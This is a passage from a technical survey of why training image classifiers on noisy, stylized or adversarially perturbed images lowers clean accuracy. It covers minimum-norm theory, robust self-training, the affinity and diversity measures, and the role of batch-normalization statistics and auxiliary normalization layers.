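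$$L(\theta) = 1\cdot(\theta_1 - 2)^2 + 10\cdot(\theta_2 - 0)^2 + 1\cdot(\theta_3 - 1)^2$$

An error in the second weight adds ten times as much to the loss as an equal error in any other weight, because the second feature varies much more.

The training set holds a single point, $(0,0,1)$, whose correct answer is 1. This fixes the third weight at 1 and leaves the other two free. Among the fits that are perfect on the training data, the method chooses the one with the smallest sum of squared weights (the minimum-norm fit). Its weights are $(0,0,1)$, and its clean error is $1\cdot 2^2 = 4$.

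Adding the point $(1,1,0)$ with its correct answer, $2\cdot 1 + 0\cdot 1 = 2$, requires the first two weights to add up to 2. The sum of squares is smallest when both are 1, so the new fit is $(1,1,1)$, with clean error $1\cdot 1^2 + 10\cdot 1^2 = 11$.

Adding one more correctly labelled example therefore nearly triples the error. It moves the first weight closer to the truth, from 0 to 1, but pushes the second away from its correct value of 0. The second feature varies more, so the change in its weight adds more error than the change in the first weight removes. This happens because the preference for small weights spreads the answer over both features without regard to how much each one varies.

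With the same two points but other weights and variances $\lambda_1, \lambda_2$, Raghunathan and colleagues find that the extra point raises the clean error when

$$\lambda_2(\theta^\star_1 - 3\theta^\star_2) > \lambda_1(3\theta^\star_1 - \theta^\star_2)$$

as long as $\theta^\star_1 + \theta^\star_2$ is positive. In the example the left side is 20 and the right side 6. If the second variance were 3 instead of 10, the two sides would be equal and the extra point would change nothing.

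The general result covers any number of features and extra points. Let $\Sigma$ be the covariance matrix of the features, $v$ the part of the true weights that the extra points newly reveal, and $w$ the part that stays hidden. Then

$$L(\hat\theta_{\text{std}}) - L(\hat\theta_{\text{aug}}) = v^\top \Sigma v + 2 w^\top \Sigma v$$

where $\hat\theta_{\text{std}}$ is the fit without the extra points and $\hat\theta_{\text{aug}}$ the fit with them. The first term is the benefit and is never negative. The second can be negative, and the extra points do harm when it outweighs the first. In the example $v = (1,1,0)$ and $w = (1,-1,0)$, so the terms are 11 and $-18$. They add up to $-7$, which is the difference between 4 and 11.

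From this they derive conditions under which extra points are safe:

- All features vary equally. In the example the error would fall from 4 to 2.
- A single extra point lies along one of the natural axes (eigenvectors) of $\Sigma$. The point $(1,0,0)$ with answer 2 would give the exact weights and an error of zero.
- The training points together cover every direction, so that $w$ is zero.

The last condition is why more data removes the effect. The harm occurs when the data leave some weights undetermined and the preference for small weights leads to the wrong values. In the example, a third independent point such as $(0,1,0)$ would determine all three weights, so the preference would no longer affect them.

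Raghunathan and colleagues also illustrate the effect with curve fitting. The true function is a staircase, and the training points sit at the front edge of each stair, so a straight line passes through all of them and is nearly right everywhere. Adding points slightly further along each stair, at the correct height, forces a smooth fitted curve to flatten at every stair. Past the last training point, the curve can then stay flat while the staircase keeps rising, so it matches the local shape but misses the overall trend.

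Adversarial training trains a network on images with small pixel changes chosen to fool its current version. A 40-layer network trained this way on all of CIFAR-10 lost 0.48 points of clean accuracy when each pixel could change by up to 1/255, and 1.94 points at 2/255. Across training sets ranging from a fortieth of CIFAR-10 to all of it, the gap in clean accuracy between adversarial and ordinary training shrank as the training set grew, as the theory predicts.

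This mechanism seems less likely to explain the loss of accuracy from corruption-style augmentation on ImageNet. The theory concerns models that fit their training data perfectly, and Yoo and Yoon's ResNet-18 was far from doing so on ImageNet. The theory also suggests that augmentation should do the most harm when data are scarce, but in their experiments DeepAugment raised accuracy on tinyImageNet and lowered it on ImageNet. The theory allows gains on small datasets, since the first term can dominate, but it doesn't explain why accuracy would drop as data become plentiful.

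### Robust self-training

The example also points to a remedy. Ordinary training gave good clean predictions, so the augmented model should stay close to those predictions wherever the extra points leave it free. Robust self-training does this in two steps:

1. Train a network in the ordinary way on clean, labelled images, and use it to label a large set of unlabelled images.
2. Train a new network on both sets, using the clean images and their perturbed versions.

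The unlabelled images show how much each feature varies, which the minimum-norm fit ignores. In the toy problem, the method minimizes the average squared difference from the ordinary fit's predictions instead of the sum of squares. It therefore minimizes $\theta_1^2 + 10\theta_2^2$ subject to $\theta_1 + \theta_2 = 2$. The solution, about $(1.82, 0.18, 1)$, has a clean error of 0.36, far below both 4 and 11. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that for noiseless linear regression with unlimited unlabelled data, robust self-training never has a higher clean error than ordinary training.

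No such guarantee exists for neural networks, so the method was run on CIFAR-10 with 500,000 unlabelled images, ten times as many as in the training set. Robust accuracy here means accuracy under attacks that could change each pixel by up to 8/255.

| Training on CIFAR-10 | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2 | 0.8 |
| Adversarial | 87.3 | 45.8 |
| Robust self-training | 91.8 | 58.5 |
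| Ordinary, plus the unlabelled images | 96.4 | 0.3 |

Robust self-training reduced the drop in clean accuracy from 7.9 to 3.4 points while improving robustness. But ordinary training also improves when it uses the unlabelled images, and the drop is 4.6 points compared with that baseline. Some trade-off therefore remains, at least for attacks of this size.

The labels from the first network matter for clean accuracy. A variant that did not use them, and only penalized inconsistent predictions on the unlabelled images, reached 83.2% on clean images, below plain adversarial training.

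A second experiment used random rotations and shifts, which are closer to corruption-style augmentation because they are not chosen to fool the network. Clean accuracy was 94.6% with ordinary training, 95.1% with random rotations and shifts, and 95.8% with robust self-training that used them, so augmentation did not reduce accuracy even without self-training. Neither experiment used noise or stylized images, so it is unknown whether robust self-training would recover the 1.54 points that Geirhos and colleagues lost by adding stylized photographs.

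### Distance from the test images

A simpler explanation is that altered images don't look like the test images, so time spent on them is partly wasted. Gontijo-Lopes, Cubuk and colleagues (2020), in *Affinity and Diversity*, turned this idea into two measurements. Affinity is the change in accuracy when a model trained on clean images has to classify augmented validation images:

$$\text{affinity} = \text{acc}(m, D'_{\text{val}}) - \text{acc}(m, D_{\text{val}})$$

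Here $m$ is the clean-trained model, $D_{\text{val}}$ the clean validation set and $D'_{\text{val}}$ the same set after one pass of the augmentation. An affinity of zero means that the alteration doesn't change the model's accuracy, and a large negative affinity means that the altered images are very different from those the model learned to classify. For example, Yin and colleagues' plain ResNet-50 scored 76.2% on clean ImageNet and 44.9% on the benchmark's Gaussian noise, averaged over severities. That noise would have an affinity of about −31 points if used as an augmentation.

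Diversity is the final training loss of a model trained with the augmentation. Varied images are harder to fit and leave a higher loss.

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues measured affinity and diversity for 204 augmentations on CIFAR-10, averaging ten runs each, and for 223 on ImageNet. Neither measure alone predicted clean accuracy. Higher affinity consistently helped when diversity was equal, and higher diversity generally helped when affinity was equal. Several of the best CIFAR-10 augmentations, including Cutout and a 45-degree rotation of half the images, had affinities below −15 points and still raised accuracy by more than two points. An augmentation that makes training images less like the test images can therefore still improve clean accuracy if it adds enough diversity.

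They also varied the share of images rotated by 60 degrees from 10% to 90%. Affinity fell steadily as the share rose, while accuracy climbed to a peak and then declined. Noise and stylization probably behave the same way, which is one reason the mixing ratio matters.

Later work is mostly consistent with this. *DivAug* (2021) reports that affinity and diversity trade off to some extent and suggests that a best compromise exists. *A Comprehensive Survey on Data Augmentation* (2024) cites several studies in which augmentation helped most when both were high.

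The pair is weak as a forecasting tool because measuring diversity requires training the model with the augmentation, after which one could measure its clean accuracy directly. The gains on CIFAR-10 are also measured against a low baseline of 89.7%, because the clean model there was trained without flips or crops. The gains were small on ImageNet, where the baseline included crops.

If augmented images lower clean accuracy because they differ from the test images, finishing training on clean images should recover some of the loss. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues switched off each augmentation partway through training and continued on clean images. Accuracy often rose quickly after the switch, and some augmentations that had been harmful now produced models more accurate than the clean baseline. They picked the best switching time for each augmentation afterwards, and on ImageNet they picked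 it by test accuracy, so the gains there look larger than a user should expect. Still, the recovery suggests that part of the loss isn't permanent.

### Images that no longer show their class

Every method so far assumes that an altered picture still shows its class, but a strong alteration can hide it. If noise hides the only markings that separate two breeds of dog, the altered pictures of both look alike, and the best possible prediction is 50% for each. The expected cross-entropy loss on such pictures can't fall below $\log 2$, or 0.69. Training with the original labels still pushes the network towards certainty on each one. A network with enough capacity may memorize the individual pictures, which wastes capacity. Otherwise it learns to be unsure about those two breeds, possibly on clean pictures too.

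Gaussian noise at the usual strengths probably makes few images unrecognizable. Yin and colleagues' noise-trained ResNet-50 classified 74.3% of clean images correctly and 69.6% under the benchmark's Gaussian noise, so most images that the network could recognize were still recognizable with the noise. For stylized images, or for DeepAugment on CIFAR-100, it is harder to tell whether images have only lost detail or have become unrecognizable, since both lower accuracy and raise the training loss. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues' diversity measure doesn't separate the two either, so an augmentation that made half the images unrecognizable would score as highly diverse.

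### Is the conflict unavoidable?

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) argues that robustness and clean accuracy can conflict in principle, even with unlimited data. The proof uses an invented task with two classes, $y = +1$ and $y = -1$. The first feature equals $y$ with probability $p$, say 95%. The other $d$ features are very weak clues to $y$. Each is a random number with mean $\eta y$ and variance 1, where $\eta$ is small.

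Each weak clue is almost useless alone, but a classifier that averages 1,000 of them with $\eta = 0.095$ is right 99.9% of the time. An adversary that can shift every feature by up to $2\eta$ can move the mean of every weak clue from $\eta y$ to $-\eta y$. The clues then all point to the wrong class, and the averaging classifier's accuracy falls to 0.1%. A classifier that uses only the first feature scores 95% with or without the attack, so the best robust classifier has almost five points lower clean accuracy than the averaging one.

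No cleverer classifier escapes. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a clean accuracy of at least $1-\delta$ implies a robust accuracy of at most

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta$$

For $p = 0.95$ the factor is 19, so a classifier with 99% clean accuracy has at most 19% robust accuracy. This is because an attacked example of one class looks exactly like a rare clean example of the other, one whose first feature is wrong. The classifier must give both the same label, so it gets one of them wrong.

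Corruption-style augmentation rarely creates this situation, because the noise and painting styles aren't chosen to oppose the label. Independent random noise with a standard deviation of $2\eta$ on every feature would lower the averaging classifier's accuracy only from 99.9% to 99.8%, since the noise cancels out in the average. Altered images also usually look altered, so in principle one network could use fur texture on photographs and ignore it on obviously stylized images. With enough data and capacity, it would not have to lose clean accuracy, because it would hardly ever mistake a clean photograph for an altered one of another class.

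By this reasoning, lost detail and destroyed labels reduce clean accuracy in most corruption-style settings because networks and training are limited. The loss is unavoidable only where an altered picture of one class is identical to a clean picture of another. That can happen when the clean test set contains noisy, blurred or painted pictures, as large photograph collections probably sometimes do, but it would affect few images.

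Raghunathan and colleagues dispute Tsipras and colleagues' account even for adversarial attacks. They argue that the pixel changes are too small for people to notice, so people already classify images both accurately and robustly, and the trade-off should vanish with enough data. Tsipras and colleagues had anticipated this argument, replying that models beat people on some benchmarks, perhaps by using fragile features that people don't see and that a robust model would have to give up. The two arguments can both be partly right, because human vision shows that good accuracy and robustness can coexist, but not that a robust model can reach the very highest accuracy.

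Their experimental results also conflict. Raghunathan and colleagues found that the drop in clean accuracy from adversarial training shrank as they trained on larger subsets of CIFAR-10. Tsipras and colleagues found that adversarial training raised clean accuracy when there were few training images, especially on the handwritten digits of MNIST, and lowered it when there were many. The two groups used different attacks, so their results need not match. Raghunathan and colleagues also describe a theoretical result by Min, Chen and Karbasi (2020) that could reconcile them. For weak attacks, the drop first grows with the amount of data and then disappears, while for attacks strong enough to change the true class it never disappears. The two groups may therefore have observed different parts of the same curve. Yoo and Yoon measured gains on tinyImageNet and losses on ImageNet, which resemble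 the part where the drop grows, though these come from one study.

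## Do mixed batch-normalization statistics cause the loss?

Training on altered images can lower any classifier's clean accuracy by removing detail, encouraging misleading fits or destroying the content that the labels describe. In networks with batch-normalization layers, it can also shift the running means and variances away from the values that suit clean images. If the weights were sound and only these statistics were off, recomputing them on clean images would restore the accuracy with little compute.

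The evidence only partly supports the idea that mixed batch-normalization statistics cause the loss. Wrong statistics probably explain some of the loss when every training image is altered. When clean and altered images share a batch, sharing the learned scale and shift parameters seems to do more harm than sharing the statistics. Most of the experiments used adversarial images, so they are weaker evidence about noise and stylization.

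### How altered images shift the statistics

Suppose that in one channel the activations of clean images have mean 0 and variance 1, while those of altered images have mean 2 and variance 4. If a share $p$ of every batch consists of altered images, the whole batch has

$$\mu = (1-p)\mu_c + p\,\mu_a, \qquad v = (1-p)v_c + p\,v_a + p(1-p)(\mu_a - \mu_c)^2$$

where $c$ stands for clean and $a$ for altered. The last term is there because the distance between the two groups adds variance of its own. With equal shares the mean is 1 and the variance is $0.5 + 2 + 1 = 3.5$. A clean activation of 0 becomes $(0-1)/\sqrt{3.5} \approx -0.53$, and an altered activation of 2 becomes $+0.53$.

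The result depends on how the batches are put together:

| Training batches | Running mean | Running variance | Clean 0 becomes, at test time | Altered 2 becomes, at test time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images only | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Half clean, half altered | 1 | 3.5 | −0.53 | 0.53 |
| Clean batches alternating with altered ones | 1 | 2.5 | −0.63 | 0.63 |
| Altered images only | 2 | 4 | −1 | 0 |

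Training only on altered images creates a mismatch. The later layers learned from activations with mean 0 and variance 1, but clean test images give them activations with mean −1 and variance 0.25. Alternating clean and altered batches also creates a mismatch. During training, the layer standardizes each clean batch with that batch's own mean and variance, so a clean activation of 0 stays 0. At test time, it uses running statistics averaged over both kinds of batch, which turn the same 0 into −0.63.

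Mixed batches are different because normalization uses the same blend of clean and altered statistics in training and at test time. A clean activation of 0 becomes about −0.53 in both, and the weights adjust to that during training. A milder problem remains, because a single scale and shift has to serve both clean activations, which fall in a narrow band below zero, and altered ones, which fall in a wider band above it.

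### The two-domain hypothesis

In *Intriguing properties of adversarial training at scale*, Xie and Yuille (2019) proposed that clean and adversarial images come from two different domains, and that it is hard for batch normalization to estimate one mean and variance for the mixture. They trained 152-layer networks on ImageNet with adversarial images whose pixels could change by up to 16/255, and tested them with a 2,000-step attack. A network trained only on adversarial images classified 39.2% of attacked images correctly. When each batch also contained the clean originals, the figure fell to 20.9%.

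Giving the two groups separate BN layers removed most of the accuracy loss. The network trained on both groups reached 79.3% on clean images when it used the clean layers, slightly above the 78.9% of a network trained only on clean images. With the adversarial layers, it reached 38.3% on attacked images. The adversarial layers also had larger running means and variances than the clean layers, as in the invented example above.

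Mixed batches did not always cause problems. Models with ordinary BN layers stayed robust when pixel changes were limited to 8/255, and Xie and Yuille cite similar findings on small datasets such as CIFAR-10. They suggest that clean and perturbed images lie closer together in these cases. If so, weak noise should disturb the statistics less than heavy noise or stylization.

Separate BN layers have their own statistics and their own scale and shift parameters, so these results don't show which of the two mattered. They also mainly concern robust accuracy. In a smaller experiment that bears more directly on clean accuracy, Xie and Yuille took a network trained only on adversarial images and fine-tuned its BN layers on clean images for a few epochs, leaving the convolutional filters unchanged. Clean accuracy rose from 62.3% to 73%, closing almost two thirds of the 16.6-point gap to ordinary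 training.

Fine-tuning a BN layer normally adjusts its scale and shift as well as its running statistics, so the 10.7-point gain is probably the most that new statistics alone would have recovered. The other 5.9 points of loss must come from the filters or from something else that new BN layers can't repair. In the reverse experiment, filters trained on clean images, with BN layers fine-tuned on adversarial ones, had 0% accuracy under attack.

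### Replacing the statistics at test time

Several groups have changed nothing but the statistics, on networks that had already finished training. Schneider, Rusak and colleagues (2020), in *Improving robustness against common corruptions by covariate shift adaptation*, blended the training statistics $\mu_s$ with the statistics $\mu_t$ of $n$ unlabelled test images:

$$\bar\mu = \frac{N}{N+n}\,\mu_s + \frac{n}{N+n}\,\mu_t$$

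and did the same for the variance. The number $N$ sets how many images' worth of weight the old statistics keep. With $N = 16$ and a single corrupted image, the new statistics contain only 1/17 of that image's values, yet the mCE of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.7 to 71.4. With the old statistics discarded and all 50,000 images of one corruption available, it fell to 62.2. The update touches about 53,000 numbers in a network of 25.6 million parameters.

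Networks trained on altered images improved as well:

| Training on ImageNet | Corruption accuracy, training statistics (%) | Corruption accuracy, new statistics (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 39.2 | 50.7 |
| Stylized images | 45.2 | 53.1 |
| Noise learned to be hard for the network | 50.4 | 58.0 |
| AugMix | 48.3 | 59.8 |
| DeepAugment | 52.6 | 61.2 |

Much of the harm from corruption therefore comes from incorrect normalization. The filters still extract useful features from a foggy or noisy photograph, but the later layers receive them at the wrong offset and scale.

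Schneider and colleagues ran a control experiment that comes close to the mixed-batch case. They shuffled all corruptions and severities together, so that the new statistics came from a blend. This barely changed the top-1 error of the ResNet-50, from 61.1% to 60.9%, whereas separate statistics for each corruption lowered it by 11.5 points. Blended statistics therefore work poorly for the separate groups, at least in a network that wasn't trained with them. A network trained on mixed batches may have adapted to them, so the experiment supports the hypothesis but doesn't settle it.

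When the ResNet-50 took its batch-normalization statistics from clean ImageNet test images, its accuracy approached the usual figure as the batch grew but never exceeded it. One would expect this, because the network was trained on clean images and its running statistics were already right for them. The result is little evidence about a network trained on noise, whose running statistics may be wrong for clean images.

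Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Batch Normalization for Improving Corruption Robustness*, got similar gains from just 32 images: a ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-C rose from 39.2% to 48.7%. They also compared batch statistics in one randomly chosen layer. Two batches of different clean photographs had nearly the same means and variances, while a clean batch and a batch with Gaussian noise differed more, even when both showed the same photographs. This supports the premise that noise shifts the statistics.

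Their results for single corruptions include a warning for anyone who wants to repair clean accuracy this way. These are for a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10 at the middle severity:

| Corruption | Training statistics (%) | Statistics from 32 images (%) | Network trained on that corruption (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 33.41 | 62.26 | 87.55 |
| Snow | 76.68 | 70.40 | 90.04 |
| Brightness | 90.44 | 82.64 | 91.59 |

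Replacing the batch-normalization statistics recovered about half of the accuracy lost to noise. It lowered accuracy by nearly eight points on brightness changes, which the network already handled almost as well as one trained on them. Thirty-two small images give an imprecise estimate of each mean and variance, so replacing statistics that were already good enough only adds error. Clean images are an even milder case than brightness changes, so 32 of them would probably be too few.

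In *On Interaction Between Augmentations and Corruptions in Natural Corruption Robustness*, Mintun, Kirillov and Xie (2021) built 512 augmentation schemes from nine basic image operations. For each scheme, they measured the distance in a network's feature space between the average of a given test corruption and the nearest of 100,000 sampled augmentations. Closer schemes gave lower error on 12 of the 15 CIFAR-10-C corruptions, with rank correlations above 0.6. They still found a strong correlation when they didn't train on the augmentations and only adapted a trained network's BN statistics to them. Part of augmentation's effect on corrupted images may therefore come from the BN statistics. The result covers only error on corrupted images, so it doesn't show how the statistics affect clean accuracy.

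### Shared statistics with separate scale and shift

In *Revisiting Adapters with Adversarial Training*, Rebuffi, Croce and Gowal (2022) tested the effect of a BN layer's means and variances separately from that of its scale and shift. They trained ResNet-50s on clean and adversarial ImageNet images together, with pixel changes of up to 4/255. Robust accuracy fell to almost zero by the end of training when both groups of images shared one set of BN layers, but stayed above 34% when each group had its own. A third network used the same mixed means and variances for both groups but gave each group its own scale and shift. It matched the network with fully separate BN layers on both clean and attacked images.

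Simple algebra shows why this can work. Suppose altered images had their own statistics $\mu_a$ and $v_a$ and the scale and shift $\gamma$ and $\beta$. The layer would produce exactly the same output with the blended $\mu$ and $v$ if its scale and shift were

$$\gamma' = \gamma\sqrt{\frac{v}{v_a}}, \qquad \beta' = \beta + \gamma\,\frac{\mu - \mu_a}{\sqrt{v_a}}$$

In the running example with $\gamma = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, altered images need a scale of 0.94 and a shift of −0.5, and clean images need a scale of 1.87 and a shift of 1. Both groups then have mean 0 and variance 1, as they would if each had its own statistics. Once the statistics are fixed, as they are at test time, separate scales and shifts can do everything that separate statistics can.

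If the two groups have separate statistics but share a scale and shift, the layer gives both the same mean $\beta$ and variance $\gamma^2$, even where different values would help.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Dual BN In Hybrid Adversarial Training*, tested all four combinations with ResNet-18s trained on half clean and half adversarial CIFAR-10 images. The table gives accuracy on clean images, which use the clean layers or parameters when the network has two sets. A ResNet-18 trained only on clean images scored 94.0%.

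| What the two groups share | Clean accuracy, attacks up to 8/255 (%) | Clean accuracy, attacks up to 16/255 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Statistics, scale and shift | 88.06 | 93.70 |
| Scale and shift only | 89.22 | 86.35 |
| Statistics only | 94.74 | 94.30 |
| Neither | 94.91 | 94.18 |

With the weaker attack, sharing everything lowered clean accuracy by about six points. Using separate statistics recovered 1.2 of those points, while using a separate scale and shift recovered all of them. The difference between 94.74% and 94.91% is 17 test images, which is too few to be meaningful.

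With the stronger attack, the network that shared everything lost almost no clean accuracy, probably because it hardly learned to resist attacks. Its accuracy under AutoAttack, a demanding set of standard attacks, was 0.48%. Using separate statistics lowered clean accuracy by seven points. Separate normalization forces both groups of images to the same mean and variance, which may have removed information that later layers needed to tell them apart. Zhang and colleagues did not test this explanation, but it fits the algebra.

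Robust accuracy depends less than clean accuracy on which batch-normalization component the groups share. For attacks of size 8/255, AutoAttack accuracy was 7.03% when the groups shared everything, 42.96% with separate statistics, 44.63% with a separate scale and shift, and 46.19% with both separate. The original claim that separate statistics help robustness is therefore partly true, but nearly all of the effect on clean accuracy came from the learned scale and shift.

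### Are clean and altered statistics really far apart?

The two-domain hypothesis relied on plots where the clean and adversarial BN layers had clearly different running statistics. Zhang and colleagues pointed out that the two branches also have different scales and shifts, which change the inputs to later layers, so the plots mixed the effect of the images with the effect of these parameters. When they sent clean and adversarial images through the same scales and shifts, the two sets had almost the same means and variances in every layer.

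They also swapped the statistics throughout training, normalizing the adversarial images with the clean statistics and the clean images with the adversarial ones. Robust accuracy hardly changed (31.25% instead of 31.67%), and clean accuracy in the same branch fell from 61.84% to 59.56%. Using the wrong group's statistics did some harm, but far less than the hypothesis would suggest, so a network can largely adapt to them during training.

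Swapping the stored statistics after training, without recomputing them, did much more damage, reducing robust accuracy at 8/255 from 51.33% to 17.1%. Recomputing the statistics by passing clean images through the adversarial scales and shifts gave 51.75%, about the same as before the swap. A layer's statistics must match its learned parameters, but which images are used to compute them matters much less.

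Zhang and colleagues propose that the network faces two tasks rather than two domains, and that these tasks, clean accuracy and robustness, conflict inside shared weights. They kept all BN layers shared and gave the network two final classifiers, one for clean images and one for adversarial images. The clean classifier scored 91.43%, and the adversarial one was moderately robust, scoring 16.50% under AutoAttack. Rebuffi and colleagues also shared every normalization layer in their vision transformer, a network that cuts a picture into patches and processes them together with one extra learned vector, the classification token. With two versions of that token, which added 768 parameters to a network of 86 million, it reached 83.56% on clean ImageNet, 0.92 points above ordinary training, and 49.87% under attack.

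### Networks without batch statistics

If mixed batch statistics were the only cause of the loss, networks whose normalization layers don't compute batch statistics should not lose clean accuracy. Results on this conflict, partly because the attacks differed in strength.

Xie and Yuille replaced BN with group normalization, which computes its mean and variance within each image. When trained on mixed batches, this network kept 39.0% accuracy under attack and scored 67.5% on clean images, compared with 62.3% for the BN network trained only on adversarial images. Rebuffi and colleagues, however, found that networks with layer or group normalization lost their robustness just as BN networks did when clean and adversarial images shared parameters. Giving each type of image its own scale and shift restored their robustness. They attribute the disagreement to their stronger attack, which pushed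 each image towards any wrong class, while Xie and Yuille's aimed at one randomly chosen class.

Zhang and colleagues report clean accuracy for the same kind of comparison, with attacks of up to 16/255 on CIFAR-10:

| Network and normalization | One scale and shift (%) | Separate scale and shift (%) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet, layer normalization | 75.12 | 88.41 |
| ResNet, group normalization | 81.85 | 91.82 |
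| ResNet, instance normalization | 92.55 | 92.35 |
| Vision transformer, layer normalization | 92.21 | 91.60 |

Instance normalization standardizes each channel of each image separately. None of these networks computes batch statistics, yet two of them lost 10 to 13 points of clean accuracy when the groups had to share a scale and shift, so blended running statistics can't have caused that loss. The two networks that lost nothing had almost no robustness under AutoAttack with shared parameters (1.20% and 1.84%), so they may not have learned the second task. For the transformer, the source appears to have swapped the labels of its two parameter sets, and the table gives the figure that clearly belongs to the clean one.

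The best evidence that batch normalization (BN) contributes to the loss comes from Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2022). *Removing Batch Normalization Boosts Adversarial Training* uses a ResNet-50 variant without BN that standardizes its weights to keep activations in range. After adversarial training on ImageNet, this network scored 74.06% on clean images, 2.00 points below ordinary training, while the network with BN scored 59.28%, 16.78 points below. The network without BN was also more accurate under a standard attack, at 23.56% compared with 13.57%.

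This result seems to attribute almost 15 points of lost clean accuracy to BN. But the two networks differ in more than their statistics, since removing BN also removes its scale and shift and changes how the weights are trained. Rebuffi and colleagues report that this kind of BN-free network is less robust to stronger attacks, so some of the recovered clean accuracy may reflect weaker robustness. Wang and colleagues also motivate the method by comparing the running statistics of a clean-trained and an adversarially trained network. The objection to such plots is stronger here because the two networks share no weights.

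Removing BN also does not make a network robust to ordinary corruption. In Schneider and colleagues' experiments, a ResNet-50 with group normalization had an mCE of 72.4, better than the BN network with its training statistics (76.7) but much worse than the BN network with adapted statistics (62.2). They conclude that networks without BN suffer a similar shift, which is hidden in their weights and therefore harder to correct.

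### From adversarial images to noise and style

Zhang and colleagues compared how far random noise and adversarial changes of the same size, 16/255, moved the statistics of a clean-trained ResNet-18, and found no significant difference, although accuracy fell from 94.0% to 86.6% with noise and to zero with the attack. The small gap found for adversarial images should therefore also hold for noise of that strength. Corruption-style augmentation is often stronger, however. Yin and colleagues' noise on ImageNet had an average strength of 0.2, or 51/255, at least three times as much.

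Statistics may matter most for stylized images. AdaIN changes the mean and variance of feature channels, which BN layers also measure, though it does so in a different network. This gives us reason to expect a larger shift, but we can't tell from it how many of the 18 points that Kalischek and colleagues lost by training only on stylized images could be recovered by correcting the statistics.

The adversarial-training experiments with separate parameters may also understate the role of statistics for noise and style. Benz and colleagues found that new statistics raised accuracy on noisy images but lowered it on adversarial ones, so statistics seem to matter more for corruption than for attacks. Separate scales and shifts may matter less for noise, however, because noise isn't chosen to oppose the label and should therefore create less conflict between the tasks.

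Existing results for corruption-style training are consistent with mixed statistics causing the loss, but don't establish it. Geirhos and colleagues recovered the clean accuracy lost to stylized images by training further on ordinary ones, and Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues saw accuracy rise quickly after switching an augmentation off. At the usual settings, new batches replace most of the running statistics within a small part of an epoch, so accuracy should rise quickly if wrong statistics caused the loss. But the other weights were also changing, and the learning rate may have been falling, which could also explain the rise.

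The direct test is to freeze every weight after noise or style training, recompute the running statistics on clean training images, and measure clean accuracy before and after. Recomputing the statistics needs no labels and little computation, because it only runs images through the network. Schneider and colleagues' advice to use at least a hundred or so images, and to shuffle them because a batch from a single class has unrepresentative statistics, applies here. Benz and colleagues lost eight points on brightness with 32 images, so several thousand would be safer. Training only the scale and shift on clean images would then show how much those parameters add. The closest result so far, the rise from 62.3% to 73% after adversarial training, combines the two steps.

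This test suits networks trained only on altered images, such as Yin and colleagues' noise-trained ones, but it could mislead after training on mixed batches. In the running example, the later layers were trained on clean activations with mean −0.53 and variance 0.29, and recomputing the statistics would change these to mean 0 and variance 1. Accuracy could then fall even if the blend had been harmful all along. For mixed batches, the four-way comparison of shared and separate parts would be more informative, with noise or stylized images in place of attacks. The ablations of split BN in the next section are a partial version of that comparison.

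## How much do auxiliary normalization layers recover?

Networks with a second set of normalization layers for altered images usually regain most of the clean accuracy they lose when trained on noise or waves, and on CIFAR-10 they often exceed the ordinary baseline. The layers account for only part of this gain, because researchers tend to return clean or mildly altered images to the training mix at the same time. In an experiment that measured the two changes separately, the milder images raised accuracy slightly more than the layers did.

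### One training step

The method comes from AdvProp, which *Adversarial Examples Improve Image Recognition* introduced in 2019 for adversarial images. Each training step has five parts:

1. Draw a batch of clean images with their labels.
2. Make an altered copy of every image. AdvProp attacks the network while it runs with its auxiliary layers. For noise or a wave, this part is only a little arithmetic on the pixels.
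3. Run the clean batch through the main branch and compute its cross-entropy loss $L_m$.
4. Run the altered batch through the auxiliary branch and compute its loss $L_a$.
5. Add the two losses and shift the weights in the direction that lowers the sum.

After training, one deletes the auxiliary layers and classifies test images with the main branch.

Let $\theta$ stand for the shared weights, $\phi_m$ and $\phi_a$ for the scales and shifts of the two sets of layers, and $\eta$ for the step size. The update is then

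$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta (L_m + L_a), \qquad \phi_m \leftarrow \phi_m - \eta\,\nabla_{\phi_m} L_m, \qquad \phi_a \leftarrow \phi_a - \eta\,\nabla_{\phi_a} L_a$$

The altered images never directly change the main normalization layers' running statistics, scales or shifts, but they affect every other weight in the network. Merchant and colleagues average the two losses instead of adding them, which has mostly the same effect as using a smaller step size.

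The auxiliary layers add only 0.5% to the number of parameters in EfficientNet-B7, the largest network in the B0 to B7 family, during training and nothing at test time. They can still have a large effect because each scale multiplies a whole channel. For example, if one channel responds to fine grain, the main layers can give it a scale of 1, so that the network can still use fur texture in clean photographs, and the auxiliary layers can give it a scale of 0.1, so that noise in that channel hardly reaches the later layers. A single set of layers would have to use the same scale for both kinds of image.

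### From attacks to ordinary augmentation

AdvProp tests auxiliary BN layers fairly, because its comparison network also trained on a mixture of clean and adversarial images. A ResNet-50 reached 76.7% accuracy on ImageNet with ordinary training. Trained on the mixture, it reached 73.5% with one set of BN layers and 77.1% with two, so the second set turned a 3.2-point loss into a 0.4-point gain. The attacks were weak, changing pixels by at most 4/255.

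Finishing training on clean images recovers nearly as much clean accuracy as auxiliary normalization layers do. An EfficientNet-B3 scored 81.7% with ordinary training and 78.2% when trained only on adversarial images. Switching to clean images for the last part of training raised accuracy to 81.5%, while AdvProp, which uses auxiliary layers, reached 81.8% with the same attack. The auxiliary layers therefore added 0.3 points over a clean finish on this network, although the gap in corruption accuracy could be larger.

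The "clean" images in the EfficientNet experiments had already gone through AutoAugment, which rotates, shears and recolours pictures. A variant therefore used three sets of normalization layers: the main set for images without AutoAugment, one auxiliary set for images with it, and another for adversarial images. Accuracy rose from 77.6% to 77.9% for the smallest network and stayed at 85.2% for the largest. The 0.3-point gain is 150 of ImageNet's 50,000 test images, which is weak evidence that separate layers might help with ordinary augmentation too.

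### What should go through the main layers?

Merchant and colleagues (2020) dropped the attack and put RandAugment images through the auxiliary layers. They varied the images put through the main layers, using a small network on CIFAR-10. The table gives the change in accuracy from 95.8%, the score of a network trained only on RandAugment images with one set of normalization layers. As before, an affinity near zero means that the images resemble the test set.

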